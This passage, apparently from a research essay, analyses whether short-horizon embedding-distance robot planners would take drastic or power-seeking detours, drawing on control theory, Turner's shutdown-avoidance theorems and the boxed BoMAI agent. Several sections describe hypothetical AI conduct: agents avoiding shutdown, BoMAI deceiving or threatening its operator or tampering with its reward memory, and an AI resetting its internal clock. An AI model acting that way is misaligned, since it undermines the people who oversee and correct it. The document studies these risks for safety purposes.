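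Even this planner has no reason to check its work endlessly. Each plan in Huang's search is a fixed list of actions, so it can't include an instruction like "look again, and move the cup back if it has slipped". Looking can lower the expected cost only if later actions in the plan can depend on what the planner sees. Bostrom's paperclip machine, which keeps checking its work, needs both a distribution over outcomes and plans that branch on what it observes.

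Huang's only experiment uses a small linear system with added noise and tests what the embeddings retain. It is not evidence about how a robot with such a planner would behave.

### What the distance leaves out

Premise 6 draws on Russell's remark, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute talk, that an optimizer will often push the variables missing from its objective to extreme values. V-JEPA 2-AC's objective covers only what the encoder preserves of the final camera view. The missing variables include everything off camera, the force on the table, the wear on the motors, and everything that happens before the last imagined step.

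The word "often" is needed because a term missing from the cost does damage only where changing the neglected variable helps lower the cost. If pushing harder on the table brings the cup closer, the search will favour more force for as long as more force helps, because the cost has no term for force. If the temperature of the next room has no effect on the view, the cost gives the planner no reason to change it. Premise 6 therefore works together with premise 2.

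Damage inside the view does increase the distance, but nobody chose by how much. Suppose a plan moves the cup and so reduces the distance by 40, while knocking over a vase adds 15. The planner would still favor this plan over doing nothing, because it reduces the distance by 25 overall. How much the vase counts relative to the cup depends on how the encoder represents them. Some visible damage may not increase the distance at all. Huang proves that the variational training objective allows an encoder to discard details that don't help to predict future embeddings. This is useful for ignoring camera noise, but the encoder may also discard a hairline crack in a plate.

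A designer might add a threshold that stops the arm once the distance falls below some value. For a feasible goal, this prevents further adjustments. For an infeasible goal whose residual distance lies above the threshold, the arm never stops. A better rule would let the arm move only if the best plan beats standing still by some minimum amount. Even when the goal is out of reach, that rule blocks the plan that tips over the table to gain 0.1. It doesn't block tilting the table to fetch the distant cup, because that gain is large. The minimum also has to be smaller than the gain from one ordinary planning cycle, or the arm would never start.

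Control engineers routinely add a penalty on the actions themselves. With a weight $\beta$, the planner would minimize

$$\lVert P(a_1, \dots, a_T;\, s, z) - z_g \rVert_1 + \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert a_t \rVert_2^2$$

The size of a gain now matters, because a drastic plan must reduce the distance by more than it adds to the effort penalty. But effort is a poor measure of harm, since nudging a vase off a shelf takes less movement than carrying it to the floor.

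If the distance is squared, the penalty also leaves the planner more willing to take penalized actions when the goal is farther away. In the example of the goal on a line, moving from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced the squared distance by 0.09 when the goal was at 1, and by 1.89 when it was at 10. A penalty of 0.5 for that movement would therefore prevent it only when the goal was at 1. With the plain distance, the reduction is 0.1 for both goals, so the penalty prevents the movement either way. V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA use the L1 distance, so a penalty on their actions would not weaken in this way merely because the goal was more remote. Planners that square the distance would need a penalty that increases with the distance to the goal.

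Huang proposes another way to add what is missing, using a separate network that turns information about goals or safety limits into its own distribution over embeddings. The system multiplies this by the predicted distribution, so an outcome gets a high probability only if it is both physically likely and acceptable. Designers would still have to specify what is acceptable. If both distributions are normal, the mean of their product is a weighted average of the predicted and desired embeddings. When the goal is infeasible, that average can lie closer to the goal than anything the arm can achieve, so a planner that treated the average as a forecast would be too optimistic.

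### Unreachable setpoints in chemical plants

Chemical plants have long used controllers with targets the plant can't always reach. An operator chooses a concentration or temperature, called the setpoint, but a disturbance or a valve's limit can put it out of reach. Traditional model predictive control (MPC) replaces an unreachable setpoint with the best steady state the plant can reach and steers towards that. *Unreachable Setpoints in Model Predictive Control* (Rawlings, Bonné and colleagues, 2008) instead keeps the unreachable setpoint in the cost the controller minimizes.

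The cost adds up the squared distance from the setpoint at every step. When the setpoint is unreachable, that distance never stays at zero, so the total over an infinite future is infinite whatever the controller does. *Optimizing Process Economic Performance with Model Based Control* (Rawlings, 2011) explains that the usual proof of stability also fails, because it relies on the optimal cost falling from one planning cycle to the next, and with an unreachable setpoint it needn't fall.

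Rawlings and colleagues nevertheless proved that the plant converges to the best reachable steady state, assuming linear dynamics, a convex cost and a model that matches the plant exactly. They also imposed a terminal constraint, which requires every plan to end at that steady state. Dughman and Rossiter's *A survey of guaranteeing feasibility and stability in MPC during target changes* describes the method in two stages. The controller first finds the reachable target closest to the setpoint, then plans a route to that target while still measuring costs from the setpoint. Limon, Alvarado and colleagues (2008) used a different controller for linear systems, which also goes to the closest admissible steady state when the requested one isn't admissible.

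Later proofs subtract the permanent residual from the cost. Rawlings (2022), in *Economic Model Predictive Control*, subtracts the cost of the best steady state from the cost of each step and adds a term whose total depends only on where the plan starts and ends. Because both ends are fixed, these changes shift every plan's total cost by the same amount, so the optimal plan stays the same. If the plant is strictly dissipative, the new cost falls at every cycle, which proves stability. Roughly, strict dissipativity means that the plant can run at a lower cost than its best steady state only temporarily, by using up something it has stored.

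A heater illustrates both the store and what Rawlings and colleagues call a fast/slow asymmetry. Suppose a thermostat is set to 25 degrees, but the heater can hold the room at no more than 20. After a sunny afternoon, the room is at 23. A controller that steers towards 20 may turn the heating down to get there sooner. A controller that minimizes distance from 25 keeps the heating on and lets the room cool slowly, because the room is closer to 25 while it stays above 20. If the room starts at 15, the same controller heats it as fast as it can.

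*Economic optimization in Model Predictive Control* (Amrit, 2008) gives an example with one state $x$ and one input $u$, where $x_{k+1} = 0.3x_k + u_k$. Profit peaks at a state of about 14.6 with an input of about 5.1, but the plant can't stay there because that input makes the state drift down towards 7.2. The best steady state is about 11.2. Relative to the peak profit, a controller that steers to the best steady state lost 642.6 dollars, and one that maximizes profit directly lost 588.2. In a second example, where a disturbance shifted the steady state, the losses were 102.6 and 48.7 dollars.

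These results are good evidence that an optimizer can miss its target forever without escalating. The controller approaches the best state it can reach and stays there, often with a valve fully open. But the theorem takes the possible actions as given, and in a chemical plant these are valve settings within fixed limits. If a robot arm can tilt the table, the best state it can reach may be one with the table tilted, and a controller that converges to that state would keep the table tilted.

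### Settling farther away than necessary

The proof by Rawlings and colleagues also assumes an exact model. In *Conditions for which MPC fails to converge to the correct target* (2008), Shead, Muske and Rossiter showed what can happen when the model is wrong. Their main example is a plant with two inputs, which can each range from −3 to 3, and two outputs, with targets of −10 and 50. Raising the first input lowers the second output, but the controller's model predicts a rise. The controller settles at a point where lowering the first input would bring the plant closer to the target, because the model predicts that this would take the plant farther away. Their figures imply that the plant ends about 39 units from the target, although it could have come within about 28.

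They made the error large for clarity, and report that much smaller errors also cause the problem. For a plant with one input and one output, they prove that the controller finds the best point if and only if its model has the direction of the input's effect right. When a plant has several inputs and outputs and only one input is at its limit, the model generally has to be very accurate. When several inputs are at their limits, the controller can tolerate larger model errors for some targets.

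Feedback doesn't solve this. The controller keeps making corrections until the output matches a reachable target, but when the target is out of reach, some gap always remains, and its size alone doesn't show whether the controller could do better. In a follow-up, *Adaptive steady-state target optimization using iterative modified gradient-based methods*, Shead, Muske and Rossiter point out that the standard correction shifts the model's predictions to match the measurements but leaves the predicted effect of each input uncorrected. Their method estimates these effects from the plant's recent steady states and occasionally moves the plant on purpose to improve the estimates.

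V-JEPA 2-AC has the same weakness. Each new camera image corrects the starting point of the next plan but not the world model's predictions of what actions do. If the goal is infeasible, the arm may stop at an embedding distance well above the lowest it could reach, because the model fails to predict that some further action would help. If that action is drastic, the error protects the surroundings, and a better model would remove the protection. The model may also wrongly predict that tipping the table would bring the cup closer, and the arm may then cause damage without getting closer to the goal.

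### Where the theory stops short of learned embeddings

Nearly all the assumptions of the 2008 proof don't hold for an embedding-distance planner. The dynamics aren't linear, since a cup stays still until the gripper touches it and may then slide or topple. The L1 distance is convex in the embedding, but the embedding depends on the arm's movements in complicated ways, so the cost isn't convex in those movements. The agent in Mylonas and Spyropoulos's two-room world got stuck in the wrong room, which couldn't happen in a convex problem. The planner also has no terminal constraint, and it scores only the last imagined step instead of summing the cost of every step.

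Angeli, Amrit and Rawlings (2009) found in *Receding horizon cost optimization for overly constrained nonlinear plants* that the controller doesn't always converge for nonlinear plants, and that in general they could guarantee only its average performance. With a suitable terminal constraint, the average cost is no worse than that of the best steady state. Some plants perform better when they oscillate than when they hold still, and in his lecture Rawlings expects an optimizing controller to push such a plant out of a stable steady state to make it cycle.

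Some results cover controllers that, like embedding-distance planners, have no terminal constraints. *Unconstrained tracking MPC for continuous time nonlinear systems* cites earlier work in which such a controller stays near the best reachable reference when the requested one is out of reach. That earlier work borrows its techniques from the theory of optimizing controllers, where the usual proofs need a condition such as dissipativity, and nobody has established one for V-JEPA 2-AC.

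A planner may fail to settle if its goal image has been edited to show a cup hanging in mid-air. A thrown cup would match the image for an instant, but no steady arrangement of the table would. If the arm could throw, a planner that scores only the last imagined step could give its best score to a throw that puts the cup in the right place at that step. Angeli, Amrit and Rawlings, in *Enforcing Convergence in Nonlinear Economic MPC*, describe ways to force a controller to settle that reduce its performance, such as adding a penalty for straying from the steady state. A similar term could make the arm hold the cup still, though the match would be worse and the designer would first have to work out which steady scene the arm should settle for.

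## How far ahead the planner must look before gathering means pays

A robot arm whose gripper can't reach a cup might do better to fetch a stick first, even though it has to move away from the cup to get it. Premise 3 requires the gain from such a detour to arrive within the time that the agent counts. An embedding-distance planner counts only the steps up to its planning horizon, so it fetches the stick only if the gain arrives by then.

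Let $D_{\text{direct}}(t)$ be the predicted distance to the goal after $t$ steps on the best direct route, and $D_{\text{detour}}(t)$ the same for the best detour. A planner with horizon $T$ that scores only the last imagined step takes the detour when

$$D_{\text{detour}}(T) < D_{\text{direct}}(T)$$

Some planners use a different cost. *UniJEPA* (2026) adds up the squared distance at every imagined step. Leaving out the squares for now, a planner that sums distances takes the detour when

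$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{detour}}(t) < \sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{direct}}(t)$$

With either cost function, the planner gathers means first only if doing so lowers the cost within its horizon by more than the direct route would.

### Fetching a stick

Suppose the distance starts at 10. Reaching straight for the cup reduces it by 1 per step until the arm is fully stretched, at a distance of 6. Fetching the stick raises the distance by 1 per step for three steps. Reaching with the stick then reduces the distance by 2 per step until it reaches 0.

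| Step | Distance, direct | Distance, stick | Sum so far, direct | Sum so far, stick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 17 | 23 |
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 24 | 36 |
| 4 | 6 | 11 | 30 | 47 |
| 5 | 6 | 9 | 36 | 56 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| 7 | 6 | 5 | 48 | 68 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 | 54 | 71 |
| 9 | 6 | 1 | 60 | 72 |
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 66 | 72 |
| 11 | 6 | 0 | 72 | 72 |
| 12 | 6 | 0 | 78 | 72 |

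With a terminal cost, the planner chooses the stick from a horizon of 7, where the stick route ends at a distance of 5 and the direct route at 6. With summed costs, the two routes tie at a horizon of 11, and the planner chooses the stick from 12. The terminal cost has the lower threshold because it leaves out the earlier steps, in which the arm is farther from the cup. If the planner squares each distance before adding, as UniJEPA does, those steps count for even more, and it chooses the stick only from a horizon of 18, where the stick route totals 720 and the direct route 734.

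For the terminal cost, we can write the threshold as a formula. If fetching takes $k$ steps and leaves the distance at $p$, the direct route stalls at $r$, and the arm then gains $g$ a step, the stick wins when

$$T > k + \frac{p - r}{g}$$

provided that the direct route has already stalled by step $T$. Here that is 3 + 7/2 = 6.5, so the first whole number that works is 7.

A slower stick needs a longer horizon to be worth fetching. If it reduces the distance by only 1 a step, fetching it gives a lower terminal cost from a horizon of 11, but a lower summed cost only from 19 (114 against 120). Now suppose the stick works at the original speed but is too short to bring the distance below 5. Fetching it still gives a lower terminal cost from 7, but a lower summed cost only from 28, because a saving of 1 a step takes a long time to make up for the higher cost of the early steps. If the stick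 can't bring the distance below 6, it isn't worth fetching at any horizon.

V-JEPA 2-AC looked one step ahead in its timed comparison, and RoboJEPA looks five steps ahead, so neither would head for the stick from the starting position. Other current planners look further, such as the one in *Zhengrong* (2026), which searches over plans of 25 controls and also scores only the final squared distance.

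We can't compare these numbers directly, since a step can be long or short. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a planner whose plans have five actions, but the simulated world carries out each action for five of its own steps, so a plan covers 25. The effect of a horizon depends on how much the machine can get done within it. If our arm could fetch the stick in one step instead of three, fetching it would be the better plan from a horizon of 4, and a five-step planner would do it. A faster machine therefore needs to look fewer steps ahead before it chooses to fetch the stick.

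The threshold also depends on where the arm is when it plans, so an arm whose horizon is too short to make it fetch a stick at the start may still fetch one later. Suppose an arm with a five-step horizon takes the direct route and stalls at a distance of 6. If another stick lies three steps from there, fetching it raises the distance to 7, 8 and 9, and using it then lowers the distance to 7 and 5, so five steps are now enough. If the only stick lies back beyond the starting point, the stalled arm would have to retrace its four steps first and would need a horizon of 11.

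### When a longer horizon doesn't help

With some cost functions, a planner won't take a detour even when it looks far ahead. Control engineers know this from wheeled robots that can drive and turn but can't move sideways. To shift sideways, the robot has to manoeuvre like a car in a tight parking space, which temporarily takes it out of position. *Model Predictive Control of Non-Holonomic Vehicles* (2022) studies a standard cost function that adds up squared position errors and squared control effort. For some vehicles, however long the horizon, there is a starting position away from the target where the best plan under this cost function is to stand still.

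The reason is roughly that a small sideways shift requires a much larger manoeuvre. To move 0.01 sideways, the robot has to drive and turn by about 0.1. The objective squares these quantities, so the manoeuvre adds around 0.01 to it, while the error it removes would add only 0.0001 per unit of time. A longer horizon gives that reduction more time to add up, but for any horizon, a small enough offset makes the manoeuvre add more than it removes. *Model Predictive Control, Cost Controllability, and Homogeneity* (2019) uses an objective that weights the directions differently, so that the robot does reach its target if the horizon is long enough.

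A planner with a terminal cost and no effort penalty would accept the manoeuvre once its horizon was long enough to complete it. Its cost includes no penalty for detours, just as it includes none for damage.

### Three meanings of "horizon"

An agent with a "short horizon" may have a short look-ahead, a short episode or heavy discounting of later rewards. A planner with a short look-ahead imagines only a few steps. The stick example varies the look-ahead. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the start until someone or something stops it. Discounting means that a reward counts for less the later it arrives.

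A planner's look-ahead can be much shorter than its episode. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* runs two tests of a planner that looks 25 steps ahead. In one, the goal is a view recorded 25 frames ahead, and the agent has 50 steps to reach it. In the other, the goal is 100 frames ahead and the agent has 150 steps, so no single plan covers as many steps as the recording took to reach the goal.

A long episode doesn't make up for a short horizon. An arm with a horizon of 6 and no second stick nearby would stay at a distance of 6 however long we let it run. A horizon longer than the episode can also cause trouble, because the cost function doesn't account for when the episode will end. If the arm has a horizon of 7 but the episode ends after six steps, it sets out for the stick and finishes at a distance of 7, when the direct route would have brought it to 6.

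Discounting multiplies each step's distance by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. If our arm looked ahead without limit but discounted, it would fetch the stick only if $\gamma$ were above about 0.87. At lower values, the early losses outweigh the later gains. Discounting gives distant gains less weight, but a large enough one can still justify a long wait, whereas a planning horizon excludes all gains beyond it.

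### Power-seeking at different discount rates

The power-seeking theorem of Turner and colleagues concerns agents that discount future rewards. Turner extends that work in a doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which includes calculations for both extremes of discounting.

At $\gamma = 0$, the agent chooses whichever next state has the highest reward. Turner proves that if every state's reward is drawn at random from the same distribution, and each action leads to one definite state, then every available action is equally likely to be optimal. The agent has no tendency to keep its options open or avoid being switched off, because options matter only for later choices.

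At $\gamma = 1$, the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. The original theorem showed that such agents tend to avoid shutdown for most reward functions.

In the earlier graph, with its off state and two rooms, a more patient agent is less likely to choose shutdown if each reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$, the agent compares only the three states it can enter next, so "off", the left room and the right room each have a one-in-three chance of being best. At $\gamma = 1$, "off" still has about a 24% chance, compared with 29% for the left room and 47% for the right room.

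Turner shows that for any discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, there is a reward function whose best policy would still change if $\gamma$ rose, so no such factor is fully patient for every goal. For example, an agent choosing between a single reward of 0.95 now and one of 1.00 a step later waits only if $\gamma$ exceeds 0.95. If the immediate reward is 0.99, $\gamma$ must exceed 0.99.

The thesis speculates further about agents with $\gamma$ close to 1. Turner compares the final states an agent could reach with 1,000 dollars and two months to those it could reach with a million dollars and two years. The second set should be much larger, so optimal agents may tend to gather nearly all the resources available. The richer agent also has almost two more years, but an agent that counts only the next few seconds benefits from neither the extra time nor the extra money.

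A planner that looks one step ahead resembles Turner's agent at $\gamma = 0$. We can conclude that it gives no weight to options it would use later, but not that all its actions are equally likely to be best, because its goals aren't random. The comparison is less exact for longer horizons because, as Tarsney points out, theorems like Turner's assume that the agent maximizes a discounted sum of rewards earned separately at each time step. UniJEPA's summed cost comes close to this form, but a terminal cost depends only on the last step.

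### An agent that doesn't want the outside world

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) tried to use a time limit to make an agent indifferent to power. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is "myopic" because it cares only about the near future. It is a mathematical construction that no real computer could run, because it has to consider an enormous range of possible models of the world.

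BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints some text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI chooses its text to maximize the total reward for the current episode. The operator can press a button to leave at any time, but the episode ends before the door opens, and all remaining steps in the episode earn a reward of 0.

BoMAI can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, and by then it has received all the reward it is designed to maximize. Gaining power outside, even by taking over the world, would come too late to increase that reward, though the agent might still seek power inside the room.

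This protection does not depend on BoMAI being weak. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes while it is learning. The proof assumes that the models BoMAI considers include the true description of the world and the mentor's true way of choosing actions. The safety argument also requires a room that leaks no information and a computer that nobody has tampered with.

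It also requires BoMAI to learn the correct world model, which is harder to guarantee. BoMAI could instead learn a model in which its reward is whatever number ends up in the computer's memory, even if that number changes later. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside that eventually alters the memory. If nobody has ever altered the memory, this wrong model fits BoMAI's experience as well as the correct one does.

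To exclude such models, Cohen and colleagues give a model less weight the more memory it uses during an episode. They reason that a model needs more memory to track the outside world during the episode than to treat it as frozen until the episode ends. If they are right, they can bring the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on harmless models as close to 1 as they like by making the penalty severe enough.

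That condition is an assumption. They support it with evidence that, among the better-performing programs on a public leaderboard for game-like tasks, memory use increased with the size of the environment. This evidence is only loosely related to the assumption, and they acknowledge that by calling it a proof of concept. A journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), also penalizes models for having more internal states, because a machine can use these as extra memory. Both versions give a guarantee for the long run, but only informal reasons for confidence in the period before that.

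A short look-ahead does not provide any of this. BoMAI plans to the end of its episode, which may be long, and it is safe because the outside world can't affect its reward in that time. An arm at a table is not isolated in this way. If tilting the table brings the cup closer within three steps, a three-step planner can benefit from tilting it. To isolate the arm as BoMAI is isolated, we would have to ensure that nothing it does beyond the permitted task could change the camera's view before the last step the planner scores.

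The end of BoMAI's episode also gets closer with every step, while the end of a receding horizon stays the same distance away. A benefit one step beyond the current plan may therefore fall within the next one. The planner still ignores everything beyond its current horizon, so it doesn't gather means for the sake of later plans, but it can use any advantage that earlier plans happened to leave.

Even BoMAI can do harm inside its room. Its reward depends on convincing the operator, which isn't the same as being right. It might also threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues think such threats would not be extremely dangerous, because BoMAI can act on the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room.

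### Goals with deadlines

Gallow's agent has to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources first would delay the delivery, which counts against doing so, much as the early steps do in a summed cost. But "as soon as possible" sets no end time for the errand, so the agent still has a use for resources after the delivery, to check on the milk.

A deadline closes this gap. If the goal is to have a quart of milk in the fridge at ten o'clock, nothing the agent does after ten can change whether it succeeded. The goal also has to be limited in amount, because an agent told to deliver as much milk as possible by ten would have a use for every truck it could get before then.

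The deadline also has to be close. An agent that finishes at half past nine has half an hour left for checking, while a deadline ten years away leaves time to build a dairy company. A repeated deadline, such as a fixed yearly quota of paperclips, gives the agent a reason to stay in operation and protect its factory, because it needs both to meet next year's quota. But it also makes extreme measures to recheck this year's count less attractive, since they might provoke people into shutting the factory down.

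The agent might interfere with the deadline. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) mentions that an AI could find ways to stop and restart its internal clock. Designers would also have to make the score depend on whether the milk was there at ten, not on a record of it, because the agent could gain by altering the record at eleven. Cohen and colleagues faced this problem with BoMAI's memory.

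Carlsmith thinks that myopic agents are more likely to give up power once they have finished with it, but also that there will plausibly be demand for agents that aren't myopic. Engineers who build robot planners already have a reason to lengthen the horizon, since a planner that looks further ahead needs fewer intermediate goal images from its users. They will want to raise a five-step horizon as soon as their models predict well enough to make a longer one useful.

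### Harm on the direct route

Haste can itself cause harm. A milk-fetching agent in a hurry might take the carton out of another shopper's hands. In Russell's story about the cancer cure, which Thorstad quotes, the system gives people tumours because that is the fastest way to run the trials. If the operator had demanded a cure even sooner, the system would have had more reason to do this.

The same applies to the arm. Suppose the distance to the goal is 10, and pressing on the edge of the table makes the cup slide towards the gripper, reducing the distance to 7 on the first step. An ordinary reach reduces it only to 9, so a planner with a one-step horizon presses on the table. The harmful plan reduces the distance immediately, so shortening the horizon doesn't prevent it.

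Turner gives a milder example in which a robot crossing a room kicks a credit card under the fridge because nobody thought to penalize that. The robot gains nothing from moving the card. The damage is a side effect of its route and happens no matter how far ahead the robot plans.

The concern for later options that makes a far-sighted agent resist shutdown can also make it careful with its surroundings. Turner's results suggest that far-sighted agents tend not to break a vase in their path straight away, because a broken vase leaves them fewer options later. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ has no such reason to spare the vase. Even a far-sighted agent has this reason only while it might have a use for the intact vase, and a goal image without the vase may provide no such use.

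*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) finds a related effect in agents that have to stop when their budget runs out. Such an agent can seek risk when its horizon is short, but it becomes risk-neutral or risk-averse as the horizon grows. Suppose an agent can earn 1 point safely, or take a gamble that yields 3 points half the time and otherwise yields nothing and destroys the agent. With one step left, the gamble is worth 1.5 points on average, so the agent takes it. With two steps left, playing safe and then gambling is worth 2.5 points, while gambling first is worth only 2.25, because a destroyed agent can't earn anything on the second step.

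An embedding-distance planner that predicts a single outcome doesn't weigh gambles like this, but it does ignore consequences that come after its plan ends. Suppose the arm pushes the cup towards the place shown in the goal image, and the cup keeps sliding and falls off the table two steps after the plan ends. The planner scores the push by the last imagined view, in which the cup is closer to its goal, so the cutoff excludes the fall just as it excludes the benefit of the stick. Two more steps of accurate prediction would include the fall.

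A planner with a short horizon can also acquire useful means without planning to. If a stick lies in the arm's path and pushing it forward moves the cup closer, the planner will use the stick because every step lowers the distance. A short horizon prevents the arm from giving up progress now to have the stick later, but the arm can still use a stick or tilt a table when doing so helps within the horizon.

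## Hierarchies, learned costs and critics that extend foresight

A short planning horizon stops the arm from going back for a stick only if no other part of the planner accounts for later consequences. The relevant limit is the effective horizon, which is how far ahead consequences can influence the chosen action, even if they fall beyond the predicted sequence. A second planner that works in longer steps can extend the effective horizon, as can a cost function that reflects how much work remains, so a planner that predicts only a few steps can act like one that predicts far more.

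### A planner that sets goals for another planner

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), by researchers at Meta and three universities and institutes, adds a high-level planner above V-JEPA 2-AC's existing planner. The high-level planner has its own world model, which predicts in longer steps. A network called the action encoder compresses a run of ordinary movements into a macro-action, which is a short list of numbers (four for the robot arm). Given a macro-action, the high-level model predicts the embedding at the end of the run in a single step. It learned this from unlabelled recordings, without rewards.

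Each planning cycle involves two searches, both by the cross-entropy method. The high-level planner looks for $H$ macro-actions whose final predicted embedding is closest to the goal embedding:

$$(l_1^*, \dots, l_H^*) = \arg\min_{l_1, \dots, l_H} \lVert F_2(l_1, \dots, l_H;\, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

Here $F_2$ is the high-level world model and $z$ the current embedding. The prediction after the first macro-action, $\tilde z = F_2(l_1^*;\, z)$, becomes the subgoal. The low-level planner, whose world model is $F_1$, then looks for $h$ ordinary actions that end as close as possible to the subgoal:

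$$(a_1^*, \dots, a_h^*) = \arg\min_{a_1, \dots, a_h} \lVert F_1(a_1, \dots, a_h;\, z) - \tilde z \rVert_1$$

The arm carries out the beginning of this plan, the camera takes a new image, and both planners start again.

The low-level formula doesn't include the goal image $z_g$, so the low-level planner moves away from the goal whenever the subgoal lies in that direction. Suppose, in the stick example, that each macro-action covers four steps and the high-level planner looks two macro-actions ahead. After eight steps, the distance to the cup is 3 by the stick route and 6 by the direct route, so the high-level planner chooses the stick. Its subgoal is the scene four steps along that route, where the distance is 11. A low-level planner with a horizon of four steps heads for that scene. If its goal were the cup instead, it would take the direct route, where the distance is 6 after four steps.

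### What the hierarchy achieved

The robot experiments used a Franka arm with a two-finger gripper. The team trained the world models on about 130 hours of robot video, using segments of up to four seconds for the high-level model. In each trial, the arm received one goal image and the gripper's position in it, but no intermediate images. The team ran 50 pick-and-place trials with each of two objects and 35 trials of opening or closing drawers. The single-level planner and the lower level of the hierarchy had the same architecture and training data, so comparing the two planners isolates the effect of adding the higher level.

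The team also tested the method in simulation. They built on DINO-WM for Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position, and on PLDM for the mazes, where it finds its way through layouts it hasn't seen before.

| Task | One planner | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-and-place, cup | 0% | 70% |
| Pick-and-place, box | 0% | 60% |
| Opening and closing drawers | 30% | 70% |
| Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
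| Push-T, goal 50 steps away | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Maze, goal 5 to 8 cells away | 100% | 100% |
| Maze, goal 9 to 12 cells away | 84% | 95% |
| Maze, goal 13 to 16 cells away | 44% | 83% |

The robot results are a fairly direct test of whether a planner can take detours, because the arm has to move away from the pictured scene to fetch the cup. The single-level planner succeeded on two of the seven drawer tasks, where a straight push or pull was enough. It failed on those that needed a preparatory movement, such as going down before moving sideways. The high-level planner supplies the intermediate goals that people chose by hand in V-JEPA 2-AC's original trials.

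In simulation, the hierarchy's gain at 75 steps comes partly from better prediction, not only from handling detours. Predicting two seconds ahead takes the low-level model up to 16 steps, each of which adds error, while the high-level model needs only one. The low-level model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the high-level model was more accurate beyond about one and a half. Network size alone doesn't explain the gain, because single-level planners of the same total size did not match the hierarchy on Push-T.

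Compressing movements into macro-actions also made the search easier. When the high-level planner used sequences of ordinary actions instead, success in the longest mazes fell from 83% to 37%.

Grasping a cup is still far from acquiring resources in Omohundro's or Bostrom's sense. Money and computing power are useful for a great many goals, whereas the arm picks up only the object it must move to match the goal image, holds it for a few seconds, and has no reason to keep it afterwards. The recordings also contain many examples of people steering robot arms to pick things up, so the planner didn't have to discover that grasping is useful. The experiment does show that a planner built from short-horizon parts can accept a larger distance now for a smaller one later, which weakens the protection from premise 3. It provides little evidence about premise 2, whether power would help, or premise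 4, whether the planner's actions include drastic ones.

### How quickly levels add up

A planner can have more than two levels. Suppose every level plans five steps ahead, and one step at each level above the lowest covers a whole plan of the level below. Two levels then cover 25 of the lowest level's steps, three cover 125, and eight cover 390,625. If the lowest level's steps last a quarter of a second, a planner with eight levels looks ahead more than a day, although each level plans only five of its own steps.

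Nobody has built such a system for robots, and the hard part is prediction. In a conversation published as LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun says that higher levels must discard detail to predict further ahead, as when we explain people's behaviour by psychology instead of chemistry. Some of the two-level planner's failures were near misses, which suggests that its coarse subgoals had lost details that a precise grasp needs. Its success rates still fall as goals get farther away.

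Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Latent Space*, trace part of this decline to the embeddings. Embedding distances level off far from the goal, so a scene 60 steps away can score about the same as one 90 steps away. They gave the higher level its own embedding space, trained on longer transitions, and switched to direct low-level planning for the last stretch. With goals 100 steps away, their system averaged 69.5% across five simulated tasks, against 38.6% for LeWorldModel. On Push-T it reached 41%, against 31% for the earlier two-level planner.

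A separate embedding space for the higher level might also change which damage the planners avoid. The higher level should ignore details that matter only for the next movement and respond to those that mark progress towards a distant goal. It may therefore ignore a vase that the arm knocks over on the way. The lower level aims only at the subgoal, so if the subgoal doesn't represent the vase, neither planner's objective penalizes knocking it over.

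When a goal is infeasible, a higher level gives the planner more possible plans, so it can reduce the embedding distance that remains. If a cup is half a metre out of reach, the best plan within five steps may be to stretch towards it, but within fifty steps there may be a drastic plan that does better.

### A one-step planner with unlimited foresight

A planner needs no long horizon at all if its cost function already contains the answer. The cost-to-go of a state is the total cost, or number of steps, still needed to reach the goal from there if one acts as well as possible. Let $D^*(s)$ be this number of steps for a state $s$, and let $f(s,a)$ be the state that action $a$ leads to. The fastest route from $s$ consists of one step followed by the fastest route from wherever that step leads, so for every state other than the goal

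$$D^*(s) = 1 + \min_a D^*(f(s,a))$$

A planner that looks one step ahead and uses $D^*$ as its terminal cost chooses the action with the smallest $D^*(f(s,a))$. By the equation, this smallest value is $D^*(s) - 1$, so each action the planner takes moves it one step closer to the goal. It reaches the goal in $D^*(s)$ steps, the fewest any planner could take, however far ahead it looked.

The result also holds when some steps cost more than others. If $c(s,a)$ is the cost of a step and $J^*(s)$ the lowest total cost of reaching the goal from $s$, then for any horizon $T$

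$$\min_{a_1, \dots, a_T} \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s_{t-1}, a_t) + J^*(s_T) \right] = J^*(s_0)$$

The horizon appears only on the left-hand side, so planning over a longer horizon can't improve the result. This assumes that the world is deterministic and that the world model and the cost-to-go are exact.

In the stick example, one step along the direct route leaves the arm at a distance of 9, and one step towards the stick leaves it at 11, so a one-step planner that minimizes distance takes the direct route. Fetching and using the stick takes ten steps, so nine remain after one step towards it. Eleven remain after one step along the direct route, because the arm has to come back first. A one-step planner that minimizes the cost-to-go, the number of steps remaining, therefore goes for the stick, whereas a planner that minimizes the final distance needs a horizon of 7 to do so.

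A true cost-to-go also treats infeasible goals differently from embedding distance. If nothing can bring about the pictured scene, the number of remaining steps is infinite from every state. All plans then tie, and reducing the residual embedding distance does not improve a plan's score. But if tilting the table would deliver the cup in thirty steps and no ordinary movement would ever deliver it, tilting is the only plan with a finite cost. An embedding-distance planner would also give partial credit for stretching towards the cup.

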